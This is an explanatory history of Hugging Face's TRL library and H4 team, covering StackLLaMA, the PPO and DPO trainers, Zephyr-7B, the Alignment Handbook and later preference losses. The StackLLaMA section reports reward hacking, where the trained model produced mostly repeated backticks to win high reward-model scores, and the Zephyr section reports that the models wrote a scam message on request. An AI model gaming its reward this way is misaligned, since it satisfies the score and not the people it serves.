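# Hugging Face's H4 team and the TRL library: who built what

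## The TRL library, the H4 team and their first shared pipeline

TRL is an open-source library for training language models after pretraining. Leandro von Werra started it in 2020 as Transformer Reinforcement Learning, and it is now maintained by Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public site for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's H4 team used TRL to train open chat models and also published recipes, meaning the data, settings and scripts needed to reproduce a particular model. Several people worked on both the library and the models, so outsiders can't easily tell who built what.

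In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training is all the later training that makes the model follow instructions, match preferences or reason better. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example responses. Other methods also need some judgment of which responses are better. A preference pair records one such judgment as two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A reward model learns from many preference pairs to give any single response a score. A model trained against a score can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Many methods therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and penalize the trained model for moving too far from it.

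### TRL before H4

TRL's early README, the introductory page of its code repository, covers only one training method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and one model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples responses from the model, scores them, and updates the model in steps of limited size.

Users ran it through the PPOTrainer class. A trainer in TRL is code that runs one training method. Users gave it triplets of a query, the model's response and a numerical reward, which could come from a person, a hand-written function or another model. Von Werra's main example used a sentiment classifier to reward GPT-2 for writing positive movie reviews. The trainer then compared the probabilities that the model and a reference model gave to the response, subtracted a penalty from the reward for any gap between them, and updated the model.

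GPT-2 also needed a value head, an extra output that gives one number per token. PPO uses this number as a running estimate of future reward, so that an update depends on whether a response did better or worse than expected. The PPO code largely followed a 2019 OpenAI paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The library had no trainer for SFT or for reward models.

By the end of 2022, TRL was one of a handful of open tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against scores that come from human preferences. In Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, published that December, Nathan Lambert, von Werra and two coauthors named three main repositories. One was TRLX, a copy of TRL that the group CarperAI had extended to handle models of around 33 billion parameters, larger than TRL itself could handle.

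Version 0.2.0 was close to a rewrite. Younes Belkada replaced the GPT-2 code with support for text-generating models in general, added encoder-decoder models such as T5, connected TRL to Hugging Face's Accelerate library for training on several GPUs, and reworked the central PPO step. Von Werra added a way to create a reference model that shares layers with the model in training, which saves memory. Edward Beeching set up automated tests, and Lewis Tunstall wrote the code that lets PPOTrainer upload a model to Hugging Face's site. Belkada, Beeching and Tunstall made their first contributions to TRL in this release. The press later identified Beeching and Tunstall as H4.

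### H4 and the people on both projects

Hugging Face formed H4 in January 2023. The fullest contemporary account is TechCrunch's November 2023 article *Hugging Face has a two-person team developing ChatGPT-like AI models*. Tunstall told TechCrunch that the team grew out of a discussion, started by ChatGPT's release, about what it would take to replicate ChatGPT's abilities with open libraries and models. The name stands for "helpful, honest, harmless and huggy". H4 trained on a cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, shared with other Hugging Face research teams. TechCrunch reported that H4 had two members, Tunstall and Beeching. Beeching said the team was deliberately small so that it could change direction quickly.

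The author lists give a much larger number. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), the paper on H4's chat model Zephyr-7B, has fourteen authors, who signed as the H4 team. Seven of them are also among the nine people named in the suggested citation on Hugging Face's *TRL* page. The other two lists come from Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook*, the repository where H4 published its recipes, and from StackLLaMA, the April 2023 project that the rest of this section follows. The table covers everyone in the TRL citation, plus Nazneen Rajani, who is not in the citation but worked on all three model projects.

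| Person | TRL citation | StackLLaMA | Zephyr paper | Handbook citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leandro von Werra | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Younes Belkada | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lewis Tunstall | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Edward Beeching | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nathan Lambert | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kashif Rasul | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shengyi Huang | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Tristan Thrush | yes | no | no | no |
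| Quentin Gallouédec | yes | no | no | no |
| Nazneen Rajani | no | yes | yes | yes |

The counts of two and fourteen are probably compatible. TechCrunch noted that Tunstall and Beeching had support from several internal teams, including the one for model testing and evaluation. Most likely, they were H4's permanent staff in late 2023, and "the H4 team" on a paper meant everyone who had helped, including TRL's founder.

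The handbook's commit history suggests that it had one main author. Tunstall made 50 of the 103 commits (saved changes to the code) in the available count, Rasul and Beeching made six each, and 26 other people made the remaining 41. Commits are a crude measure, since one can contain a typo fix or a whole recipe. Von Werra and Belkada, who did most of the work on the 0.2.0 rewrite of TRL, are missing from the handbook's citation. So although the two groups overlapped heavily, some people in the overlap mostly built the library and others mostly built models with it.

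By June 2024, Lambert had left Hugging Face and was a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Super Data Science Podcast's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* (2024) described Lambert as having helped build Hugging Face's RLHF research team. Tunstall's profile and von Werra's Hugging Face profile both still listed Hugging Face in June 2026.

The most visible name on TRL today is Gallouédec, who worked on neither StackLLaMA nor Zephyr. Gallouédec, Liu and colleagues announced the library's first major version in *TRL v1.0* in March 2026. In November 2026, Gallouédec's Hugging Face profile listed both the TRL and H4 groups, so the two still had at least one listed member in common. Nusca's *It's official* reported in September 2026 that Nvidia would acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

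### StackLLaMA

On April 5, 2023, Beeching, Belkada, Rasul, Tunstall, von Werra, Rajani and Lambert published StackLLaMA on the Hugging Face blog. It was a model, a set of scripts and a long tutorial, and it showed how to take a base model through all the stages of RLHF. The team stored the results under three accounts, which shows how mixed the effort was. H4's account held the preference dataset, von Werra's personal account held the processed pairs, and an account for TRL held the finished model.

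The base model was the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters, and the task was to answer questions from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. The team chose this source to avoid paying for human feedback. Users of the sites had already voted on the answers, and the people who asked the questions had marked the ones they accepted. The team turned this into scores with a rule from Askell and colleagues (2021):

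score = round(log₂(1 + upvotes)) + a

Here "round" means to the nearest whole number, and a is 1 for the accepted answer and 0 for any other. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3, or 4 if the questioner accepted it, the same as an unaccepted answer with 15 upvotes. The logarithm keeps a few very popular answers from dominating. Two answers to the same question with different scores make a preference pair. Some questions had dozens of answers, so the team sampled at most ten pairs per question.

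Memory was the main practical obstacle. Each parameter takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format, plus about 8 bytes for the optimizer, the part of the program that computes updates. For 7 billion parameters, that comes to about 70 GB before any intermediate results, which in practice is too much for one 80 GB A100. The team got around this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small added layers called adapters. With the frozen weights in an 8-bit format, the model takes 7 GB. As a rule of thumb, the team allowed 1.2 to 1.4 GB per billion parameters for the whole setup, or about 8 to 10 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

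The SFT stage used ordinary next-token training on Stack Exchange text for a few thousand steps to make the model competent at the task before reinforcement learning. To avoid wasting computation on padding, the scripts joined many texts end to end and cut the result into equal-length chunks.

For the reward model, the team trained another LLaMA adapter to output a score r for any answer to a question. For each preference pair, the training loss was:

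loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, read here as the probability that the chosen answer is the better one. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a 2-point lead for the rejected answer gives 2.13. Only the difference between the scores matters, not their absolute values. The team trained the reward model on 100,000 pairs for a few hours on eight A100s and tested it on 50,000 others. It picked the better answer 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The team argued that the task is very hard even for people, which seems fair given how noisy upvotes are, but the next stage still optimized against a reward model that was wrong on a third of pairs.

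In the PPO stage, the model wrote answers to questions, the reward model scored them, and PPOTrainer updated the model's adapter. The reward that PPO worked with was not the raw score. It included a penalty for departing from the reference model, which was the model as it stood after SFT:

R = r − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The fraction is the trained model's probability of answer y to question x, divided by the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Suppose the reward model scores an answer 2.0, β is 0.2, and the log-ratio is 3, meaning the trained model now assigns the answer about 20 times the probability that the reference model does. The penalty is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the reward is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. Averaged over many samples, the log-ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart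 two probability distributions are. Adapters helped here too, because the trained and reference models could share one frozen copy of the weights.

This stage ran for 20 hours on 24 A100s, though the team thought 20 hours on eight would give decent results. Reward stopped rising after around 1,000 steps.

The most useful part of the tutorial may be its list of problems. In some runs the reward suddenly shot up, and the output turned out to be mostly repeated backticks, the marks that open a block of code. Stack Exchange answers that contain code tend to rank higher, and the reward model was giving high scores to the marks alone. This was fairly rare, and the KL penalty should generally counteract it. But the penalty can also cause problems, because the log-ratio for a single answer can be negative. In the example above, a value of −3 would turn the penalty into a bonus and raise the reward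 to 2.6. These cases average out with plain sampling, but not when the generation settings force or suppress particular tokens, for instance by forbidding the model to end its answer before a minimum length. PPO then raises the reward by pushing the log-ratio down, and training becomes unstable. The team recommended starting with the simplest sampling method. It did not explain the occasional spikes in the loss.

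StackLLaMA provided little evidence of the model's quality. The team published training curves, the 67% figure and an online demo, but no benchmark score and no comparison with the SFT model it started from. They ended the tutorial by describing evaluation as the next step for any real use. The project did show that the whole pipeline ran on open tools and, with adapters, could run on a single GPU.

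Within about two months of its release, outside researchers were using StackLLaMA's data as a common test bed for training methods. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (June 2023) used the processed pairs for SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning on the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Its researchers compared PPO with their own method, APA. APA reached a higher reward faster, and with GPT-4 as the judge it produced better answers than either SFT or PPO. Because the researchers were promoting APA, the results are not neutral evidence against PPO.

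### How the parts entered the library

When StackLLaMA came out, TRL had a trainer for only one of the three stages. PPOTrainer handled the sampling, the penalty and the updates. It could also train adapters, because Beeching had connected TRL to PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar techniques, in *v0.4.0*. This made it possible to train a 20-billion-parameter model, whose weights take 40 GB in 16-bit format, on a consumer GPU with 24 GB.

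The code for the other two stages was in the recipe's scripts. For SFT, the team used the general-purpose trainer from Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library. For the reward model, they wrote RewardTrainer, a short class that added the pair loss to the same trainer.

Both stages got official trainers in TRL version 0.4.2, whose release notes were titled *QLoRA RLHF, SFT Trainer and RewardTrainer*. Belkada wrote SFTTrainer and RewardTrainer, which reduced each stage to a few lines of code. RewardTrainer was probably based on the trainer in the StackLLaMA script, though no connection is stated in the release notes. The two have the same name and do the same job, and Belkada worked on both.

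The same release included other parts of the project. Beeching contributed the StackLLaMA scripts as an official example, and Lambert added a LLaMA tutorial to the documentation. The tutorial, *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, repeats the blog post's walkthrough nearly word for word and refers readers to the post for the evaluation. Belkada also added a warning for negative KL values, which had destabilized StackLLaMA's training, and later loosened the check.

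The example soon broke because its scripts were incompatible with newer versions of Accelerate, PEFT and Transformers, which TRL depends on. A contributor with the username teticio fixed the instructions and a broken function, and added a setting to avoid running out of memory. Then mnoukhov, an outside contributor new to TRL, repaired SFT, reward-model training, adapter merging and the PPO stage in three changes. TRL's maintainers thanked mnoukhov in the release notes and called the repaired examples "completely reproducible".

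TRL's developers also came to present the library using StackLLaMA's sequence of stages. A later TRL README describes a "full stack library" that runs from SFT through reward modeling to PPO. An older version of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation instructs users to train a model with SFTTrainer, then a reward model with RewardTrainer, before starting PPO.

### Where PPO stands now

TRL was created to run PPO, one of StackLLaMA's three stages, but its PPOTrainer is now experimental. Since version 1.0, TRL has had a stable part, which its developers promise won't break users' code between major versions, and an experimental part, where anything may change or disappear in any release. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) lists stable trainers for SFT and reward modeling, the two StackLLaMA stages that began as scripts, and for three methods that came to TRL after StackLLaMA: DPO, which learns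 from preference pairs without a reward model; GRPO, which scores several responses to a prompt against each other; and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO.

Hugging Face decides which methods become stable by weighing how much people use them against how much work they take to maintain. PPO takes a lot of work. Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer* page describes a trainer that uses four models: the one being trained, a reference model, a reward model and a value model. The interface has also changed a good deal. In 2023 users wrote the training loop themselves and passed PPOTrainer each batch of queries, responses and rewards, much as they had in the GPT-2 days. Now they pass it the models and a dataset, and it runs the loop.

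The method still works in its current version. Hugging Face tested it on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts and, unlike with StackLLaMA, compared the results before and after PPO. GPT-4o mini, used as the judge, chose the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model it started from.

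## Zephyr-7B and the DPO trainer

In late May 2023, nearly two months after StackLLaMA, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) described a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. Kashif Rasul then wrote a DPO trainer and submitted it to TRL as pull request 416. It was released as DPOTrainer in TRL 0.5.0. In October 2023, H4 published Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with TRL and DPO. On November 10, the team released the Alignment Handbook, with the code to reproduce Zephyr-7B.

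So TRL had the DPO trainer before H4 had Zephyr-7B. This order doesn't show that the trainer was independent of H4, since Rasul also coauthored the Zephyr paper. But the release notes, Hugging Face's *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, present it as a general tool for "anyone that wants to use it" and don't mention an H4 model.

### How DPO works

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same goal as StackLLaMA's PPO stage, a high reward without straying far from the reference model. For any given reward r, the model that best meets it has a known formula:

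π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

The ideal model π\* multiplies the reference model's probability for answer y to question x by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 0.1, a reward of 0.5 multiplies the probability by e⁵, or about 148. Dividing by Z(x) then makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Computing Z(x) is impractical because it requires summing over every possible answer, so the formula doesn't directly give a way to train a model.

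The way around this is to solve the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

(The Zephyr paper prints this equation without the first logarithm. This is probably a typo, since the loss a few lines later includes it.) Read this way, any language model implies a reward for each answer, based on how much more likely it makes the answer than the reference model does. The pair loss for StackLLaMA's reward model used only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. Putting the implied rewards into that loss gives the DPO loss:

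loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)))

Here y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one, and π is the model being trained. Each logarithm is positive if training has made that answer more likely and negative if less likely. The coefficient β converts these log-ratios into rewards, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

For example, if β = 0.1 and the log-ratio is +5 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one, the implied rewards are 0.5 and −1.0, a margin of 1.5. The logistic function σ converts that margin into a probability of 0.82 that the chosen answer is better, which gives a loss of about 0.20. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

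Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get larger updates. The weight on each update is σ(rejected answer's reward − chosen answer's reward), which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.18 in the example above. It would be 0.82 if the model favored the rejected answer by 1.5 instead. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate.

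The loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −5 and −20 give the same loss as +5 and −10, even though in the first case the chosen answer has become about 148 times less likely. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* page shows chosen answers becoming less likely in a version of Zephyr trained with adapters. On evaluation pairs, the average implied reward was −0.86 for chosen answers and −1.53 for rejected ones, so training had made both kinds less likely on average, the rejected ones more so. The model ranked 74% of pairs correctly.

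Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and did as well or better at summarization and single-turn dialogue. Those tests did not show whether it would produce a good general chat model. Lambert recalled in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that people took until about the fall of 2023 to find the right data and settings.

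### What DPOTrainer supplied

TRL's DPO support builds on working code that the method's inventors had already published. Hugging Face credits the original implementation by Eric Mitchell, one of the DPO paper's three lead authors, and colleagues. Lambert's version of the loss takes four lines, and most of the work in a trainer is in the code around them.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page for TRL 0.7.4, from late 2023, describes how DPOTrainer worked. Users passed in a model, a value for β (0.1 by default) and a dataset with three columns: prompt, chosen and rejected. DPOTrainer made the reference model if they didn't provide one. It ran the chosen and rejected answers through the model together, which is faster on several GPUs than two separate passes, and then computed the loss. It also logged the implied rewards, the margin between them and the share of pairs ranked correctly, so users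 could see whether training was working.

Unlike PPOTrainer, DPOTrainer needed no value head or reward model. The model also didn't have to generate answers during training, which removed the sampling settings that had destabilized some StackLLaMA runs.

### The Zephyr recipe

H4 started from Mistral 7B, which the team considered the best base model of its size, and then trained it through distillation, which means training a model on the output of stronger ones. No human wrote or rated anything specifically for Zephyr.

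For SFT, Tunstall and colleagues used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They first trained on all of it, but the resulting model got capitalization wrong and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team fixed the capitalization errors, which affected about 5% of the data, and filtered out the unhelpful responses, leaving about 200,000 dialogues.

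The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from various models. GPT-4 had rated the responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, H4 took the response with the highest average score as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. The team picked at random because it wanted more variety and a harder task, though always taking the worst response would have given clearer pairs.

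This departs from the original DPO procedure, in which the reference model writes both answers in each pair. Zephyr's preference data contained only other models' answers.

| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 200,000 dialogues | about 64,000 pairs |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size | 512 | 32 |
| Passes over the data (epochs) in the final model | 1 | 3 |
| β | none | 0.1 |

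The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 40 times smaller for DPO than for SFT. H4 trained all the weights, not just adapters as in StackLLaMA, and used the DeepSpeed library to spread the model over several GPUs. Runs typically took 2–4 hours on 16 A100s, or 32–64 GPU-hours. StackLLaMA's PPO stage alone had taken 480 GPU-hours. The two projects differ in too many ways for a direct comparison of DPO and PPO, but the recipe needed little enough compute for many more groups to try it.

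### How good Zephyr was

Zephyr-7B's main result was on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 160 questions, half of them follow-ups, from 1 to 10. It scored 7.34, against 6.86 for Llama2-Chat-70B, a Meta model ten times its size trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and Llama2-Chat-70B 92.7%. Llama2-Chat-70B also led on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 69.8% to 61.4%. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models at math and coding.

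Some of the credit for Zephyr-7B's performance belongs to its base model, Mistral 7B. Mistral-Instruct, another chat model built on it, scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, nearly matching Llama2-Chat-70B without H4's recipe. The team's ablation, which added or removed one training step at a time, gives a better idea of what DPO contributed.

| Training on top of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
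| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO (final Zephyr-7B) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

DPO alone failed largely because the model never learned the chat format. In one example it answered a riddle correctly and then kept printing the markers that separate the user's turns from its own. After SFT, one epoch of DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench. Tunstall and colleagues described the gains on both benchmarks as large, but the AlpacaEval gain was only 0.4 points, well within the uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each score. The case for DPO looks stronger with three epochs. In the third row, imitating UltraFeedback's best responses made the model worse, so the improvement from learning from comparisons didn't come simply from seeing those responses.

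The best Zephyr-7B model came from one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO. After the first DPO epoch, the model ranked its training pairs perfectly, which is a standard sign of overfitting (memorizing the training data instead of learning something general), but its chat scores didn't fall. When the team ran SFT for more than one epoch, longer DPO training did lower the scores. The paper doesn't explain either finding.

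The main weakness of the evidence is that GPT-4 scored both chat benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that it favors models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong. Zephyr was especially exposed to this because GPT-4 had also produced the ratings behind every preference pair. The gain from DPO probably reflects both better answers and a closer match to GPT-4's preferences, and these benchmarks can't separate the two.

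The team also said it had not considered safety, such as whether the model gives harmful or illegal advice. When asked to write a scam text message, both the SFT and DPO models complied, though the DPO model added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes. The team thought adding examples of harmful requests to the DPO data would probably help.

In a lecture, Lambert, a Zephyr coauthor and so not a neutral judge, credits Zephyr and the Allen Institute's Tülu 2 with opening "the floodgates of post-training research". He also argues that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. Zephyr fits that view fairly well, since DPOTrainer was available to anyone and H4's main additions were the choice of Mistral, the filtered dialogues, the pairing rule and a set of training settings that worked. Lambert now thinks DPO can produce a solid model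 but not the best one.

### Inside the handbook

According to Hugging Face, the handbook's first release consisted mainly of scripts for training and evaluating models and recipes containing the settings. Each recipe was a YAML file, a plain-text list of named values, with all the parameters for one training run. Zephyr's SFT and DPO stages were separate runs, so each needed its own recipe. The instructions specified an exact version of PyTorch, the software underneath all of these libraries, because a different version could change the results. On the same day, H4 released No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 instructions and responses written entirely by people.

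A 2024 version of Hugging Face's code for the handbook shows where H4's work stopped and TRL's began. The shared code behind the scripts does four main jobs:

- It reads the YAML file and lets users override values from the command line.
- It mixes datasets in given proportions and shuffles them with a fixed random seed, so that the order is the same every time.
- It turns each conversation into a single text with markers for the speakers. For preference data, it treats the last message as the response and everything before it as the prompt.
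- It removes training examples that contain text from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, so that the model can't score well by having seen the answers.

The handbook relies on TRL's DPOTrainer for both the DPO loss and the general training loop, which DPOTrainer inherits from the Transformers library. The handbook's DPOConfig, the class that holds the settings for a DPO run, is also TRL's class, with two new defaults and two added settings for logging and uploading.

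H4 originally planned for the handbook to cover SFT, reward modeling, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and DPO. By July 2025, Hugging Face had published recipes for models as recent as SmolLM3, but the README listed scripts only for continued pretraining, SFT, DPO and ORPO, a later preference method. The table of contents still listed reward modeling and rejection sampling.

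### What H4 members added to TRL

Several Zephyr coauthors improved DPOTrainer around the time of the model's release and afterward. In TRL version 0.7.3, whose Hugging Face release notes are titled *IterativeTrainer, NEFTune and major bugfixes for DPOTrainer and Distributed Training*, Edward Beeching added options to the SFT and DPO trainers to control how they load a model. These options suit the handbook's design, since a text file can hold a model's name and loading options but not a loaded model, although the notes don't give Beeching's reason for adding them. Younes Belkada fixed problems with DPO's memory-saving features in the same release.

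Zephyr coauthors made more changes in version 0.7.5, according to Hugging Face's *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*. Beeching fixed how the trainer collects rewards and text from several GPUs. Rasul let the trainer reuse the reference model's probabilities if they are already in the dataset. Because the reference model never changes, users can compute these probabilities once and train without keeping a second model in memory, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. Lewis Tunstall added command-line settings to the SFT example. Shengyi Huang, another Zephyr coauthor, later removed TRL's dependence on tyro, a library for command-line settings, according to Hugging Face's *DPO important fixes*.

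People outside H4 also contributed to DPOTrainer. A first-time contributor with the username mengban fixed its DeepSpeed configuration, even though H4 had trained Zephyr with DeepSpeed. Hugging Face credited another first-time contributor, Jon Durbin, with a change in version 0.7.8 that lets users put the trained and reference models on separate devices, or use one model for both by switching adapters.

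It is harder to show that any code moved from the handbook into TRL. The best candidates are three helper functions for loading models with adapters or in compressed formats, which have the same names in the handbook and in Hugging Face's example DPO script for TRL. Someone probably copied them from one project to the other, but the names alone don't show in which direction.

Chat formatting is a similar case. The handbook had its own code to turn conversations into text for DPO. According to Hugging Face's notes, Quentin Gallouédec built that step into DPOTrainer in TRL 0.12, so users no longer had to do it themselves. However, Gallouédec had not worked on Zephyr, and the notes don't mention the handbook.

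The current version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page uses a dataset from H4's account to show how to train models that handle images. Its main example uses "ultrafeedback_binarized", a version of UltraFeedback from a TRL account. H4 gave its own set of pairs the same name.

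## How later preference methods were added: IPO, KTO and ORPO

After writing DPOTrainer, Kashif Rasul added three more losses to it in TRL 0.7.5: IPO, cDPO and an early form of KTO. Hugging Face announced them as enhancements to the trainer, and users could switch between them by changing one setting. ORPO and CPO arrived in version 0.8.2, each with its own trainer.

The difference is probably due to the data and models each method needs. Adding a method that uses preference pairs and a reference model, as DPO does, only requires replacing the few lines that compute the loss, while a method that uses other data or has no reference model needs much more new code.

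### What the new losses change

The DPO loss is −log σ(β·g), where g is the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. This loss keeps falling as g grows. If the data always favors one answer over another, the loss puts no limit on g, and the pull toward the reference model loses its effect.

A DeepMind team proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to prevent this kind of overfitting. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) describes the team's toy test with three possible answers. DPO pushed the probability of the preferred answer almost to 1 however strong the regularization was, while IPO's result changed with the setting. IPO does this by giving the gap a target. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, write the loss in a form equivalent to:

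loss = (1/2 − β·g)²

The IPO loss is zero when the gap g equals 1/(2β), so β = 0.1 gives a target gap of 5. With that target, a gap of 10 has the same loss as no gap, and training reduces it toward 5.

The second addition, cDPO, assumes that some share ε of the preference labels are wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(β·g) − ε · log σ(−β·g)

If ε is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer a 90% probability of being the better one. With β = 0.1, that means a gap of about 22. The table shows each loss at different gaps for these settings. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

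| Gap g | DPO | IPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 22 | 0.11 | 2.89 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 6.25 | 0.35 |

According to Argilla, Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, responded to the criticism with a one-page document that argued for DPO and proposed some changes to deal with the regularization problem.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes a bigger change, because it doesn't need pairs. Each training example is one response with a label, desirable or undesirable. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people weigh gains and losses. In Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page, the loss for a response with log-ratio r is:

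- desirable: w · (1 − σ(β · (r − KL)))
- undesirable: w · (1 − σ(β · (KL − r)))

KL is an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference overall, and is the baseline for judging a single response. TRL computes it by matching each prompt with a response to some other prompt in the batch. If β is 0.1, r is 15, KL is 5 and w is 1, the loss is 0.27 for a desirable response and 0.73 for an undesirable one.

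The weight w corrects for an imbalance between desirable and undesirable examples. Hugging Face recommends setting the weights so that the total weight of the desirable examples is between 1 and 4/3 times that of the undesirable ones. With 1,000 desirable and 4,000 undesirable responses, the desirable ones should each get a weight between 4 and 5.3.

KTO is appealing in practice because it can learn from thumbs up or down ratings, which are much easier to collect than comparisons. Its inventors, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, reported that it matched or beat preference-based methods on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But the version in TRL 0.7.5 was a loss for pairs, so it still needed comparisons.

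### H4's comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO

In January 2024, H4 used the new losses to compare the three methods on two models, in a recipe called *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*. H4 took Zephyr after SFT but before DPO and trained it further on UltraFeedback. It trained OpenHermes-2.5, an existing chat model also built on Mistral 7B, on preference data from OpenOrca.

For each model and method, H4 tried ten values of β (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1) and kept the learning rate fixed. A script with three nested loops launched the 60 training runs. All three methods were options in one trainer, so each run could start the handbook's DPO script with a different loss name and β. H4 also released the data and some of the models in the Hugging Face collection *comparing dpo with ipo and kto*.

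The results on MT-Bench, the chat benchmark H4 had used for Zephyr-7B, were mixed. Argilla reported that IPO helped with Zephyr but not with OpenHermes, and found the evidence for it inconclusive. H4 had included the tiny β of 0.01 in every comparison because, it noted, that value could be effective in some configurations.

There are several reasons not to read this as a ranking of the methods:

- The script launches one run per setting, and MT-Bench is a small test, so small differences could easily be noise.
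- The best learning rate can depend on β. In its current advice on KTO, Hugging Face tells users to lower the learning rate as β falls, which a comparison at a fixed rate can't do.
- H4 tested KTO only on pairs. That is fair to DPO and IPO, but it leaves out the unpaired data that KTO was designed for.
- A given β doesn't mean the same thing in each loss. In IPO it sets a target for the gap, while in DPO the gap has no target.

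### The change to TRL's IPO loss

Hugging Face also reported in the notes for TRL 0.7.11 that it had fixed "issues with respect to IPO loss", and that its newest experiments then gave consistent results. It didn't explain there what had been wrong, but Grinsztajn and colleagues trace one change in TRL's IPO code to pull request 1265, whose number is in the same range as those of the release's other changes. That change made TRL average the log-ratio over the tokens of each answer, whereas the original code had almost certainly summed it.

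For example, suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and a total log-ratio of +20, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens and a total of −10. With β = 0.1, the target is 5.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | +20 | −10 | 30 | shrink the gap toward 5 |
| Averaged | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | widen the gap toward 5 |

So the same pair pushes the model in opposite directions. With summing, the target is also the same for a ten-word answer as for a full page, even though tiny changes to each token can add up to a large total in a long answer.

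This matters for H4's comparison if its first IPO runs used the original code. With summing, nine of the ten values of β would have set a target of 5 or less for the whole answer, holding the model very close to the reference. Only β = 0.01, with a target of 50, would have left it much room to diverge. H4's comparison was probably among the "newest experiments" that Hugging Face mentioned, and it may have exposed the problem, but the release notes don't connect the two. In March 2024, Argilla was still warning readers that a "discrepancy" required them to use TRL's development version for IPO. Argilla's account of the results doesn't specify which version of the loss produced them.

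Whether summing was a mistake is debatable. The IPO paper tested the method only on simple choice problems, not language models, and Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that the paper never discussed averaging. Ordinary DPO also sums. Rasul's first version was therefore a reasonable reading of the paper, and the problem became visible only when people trained language models with it.

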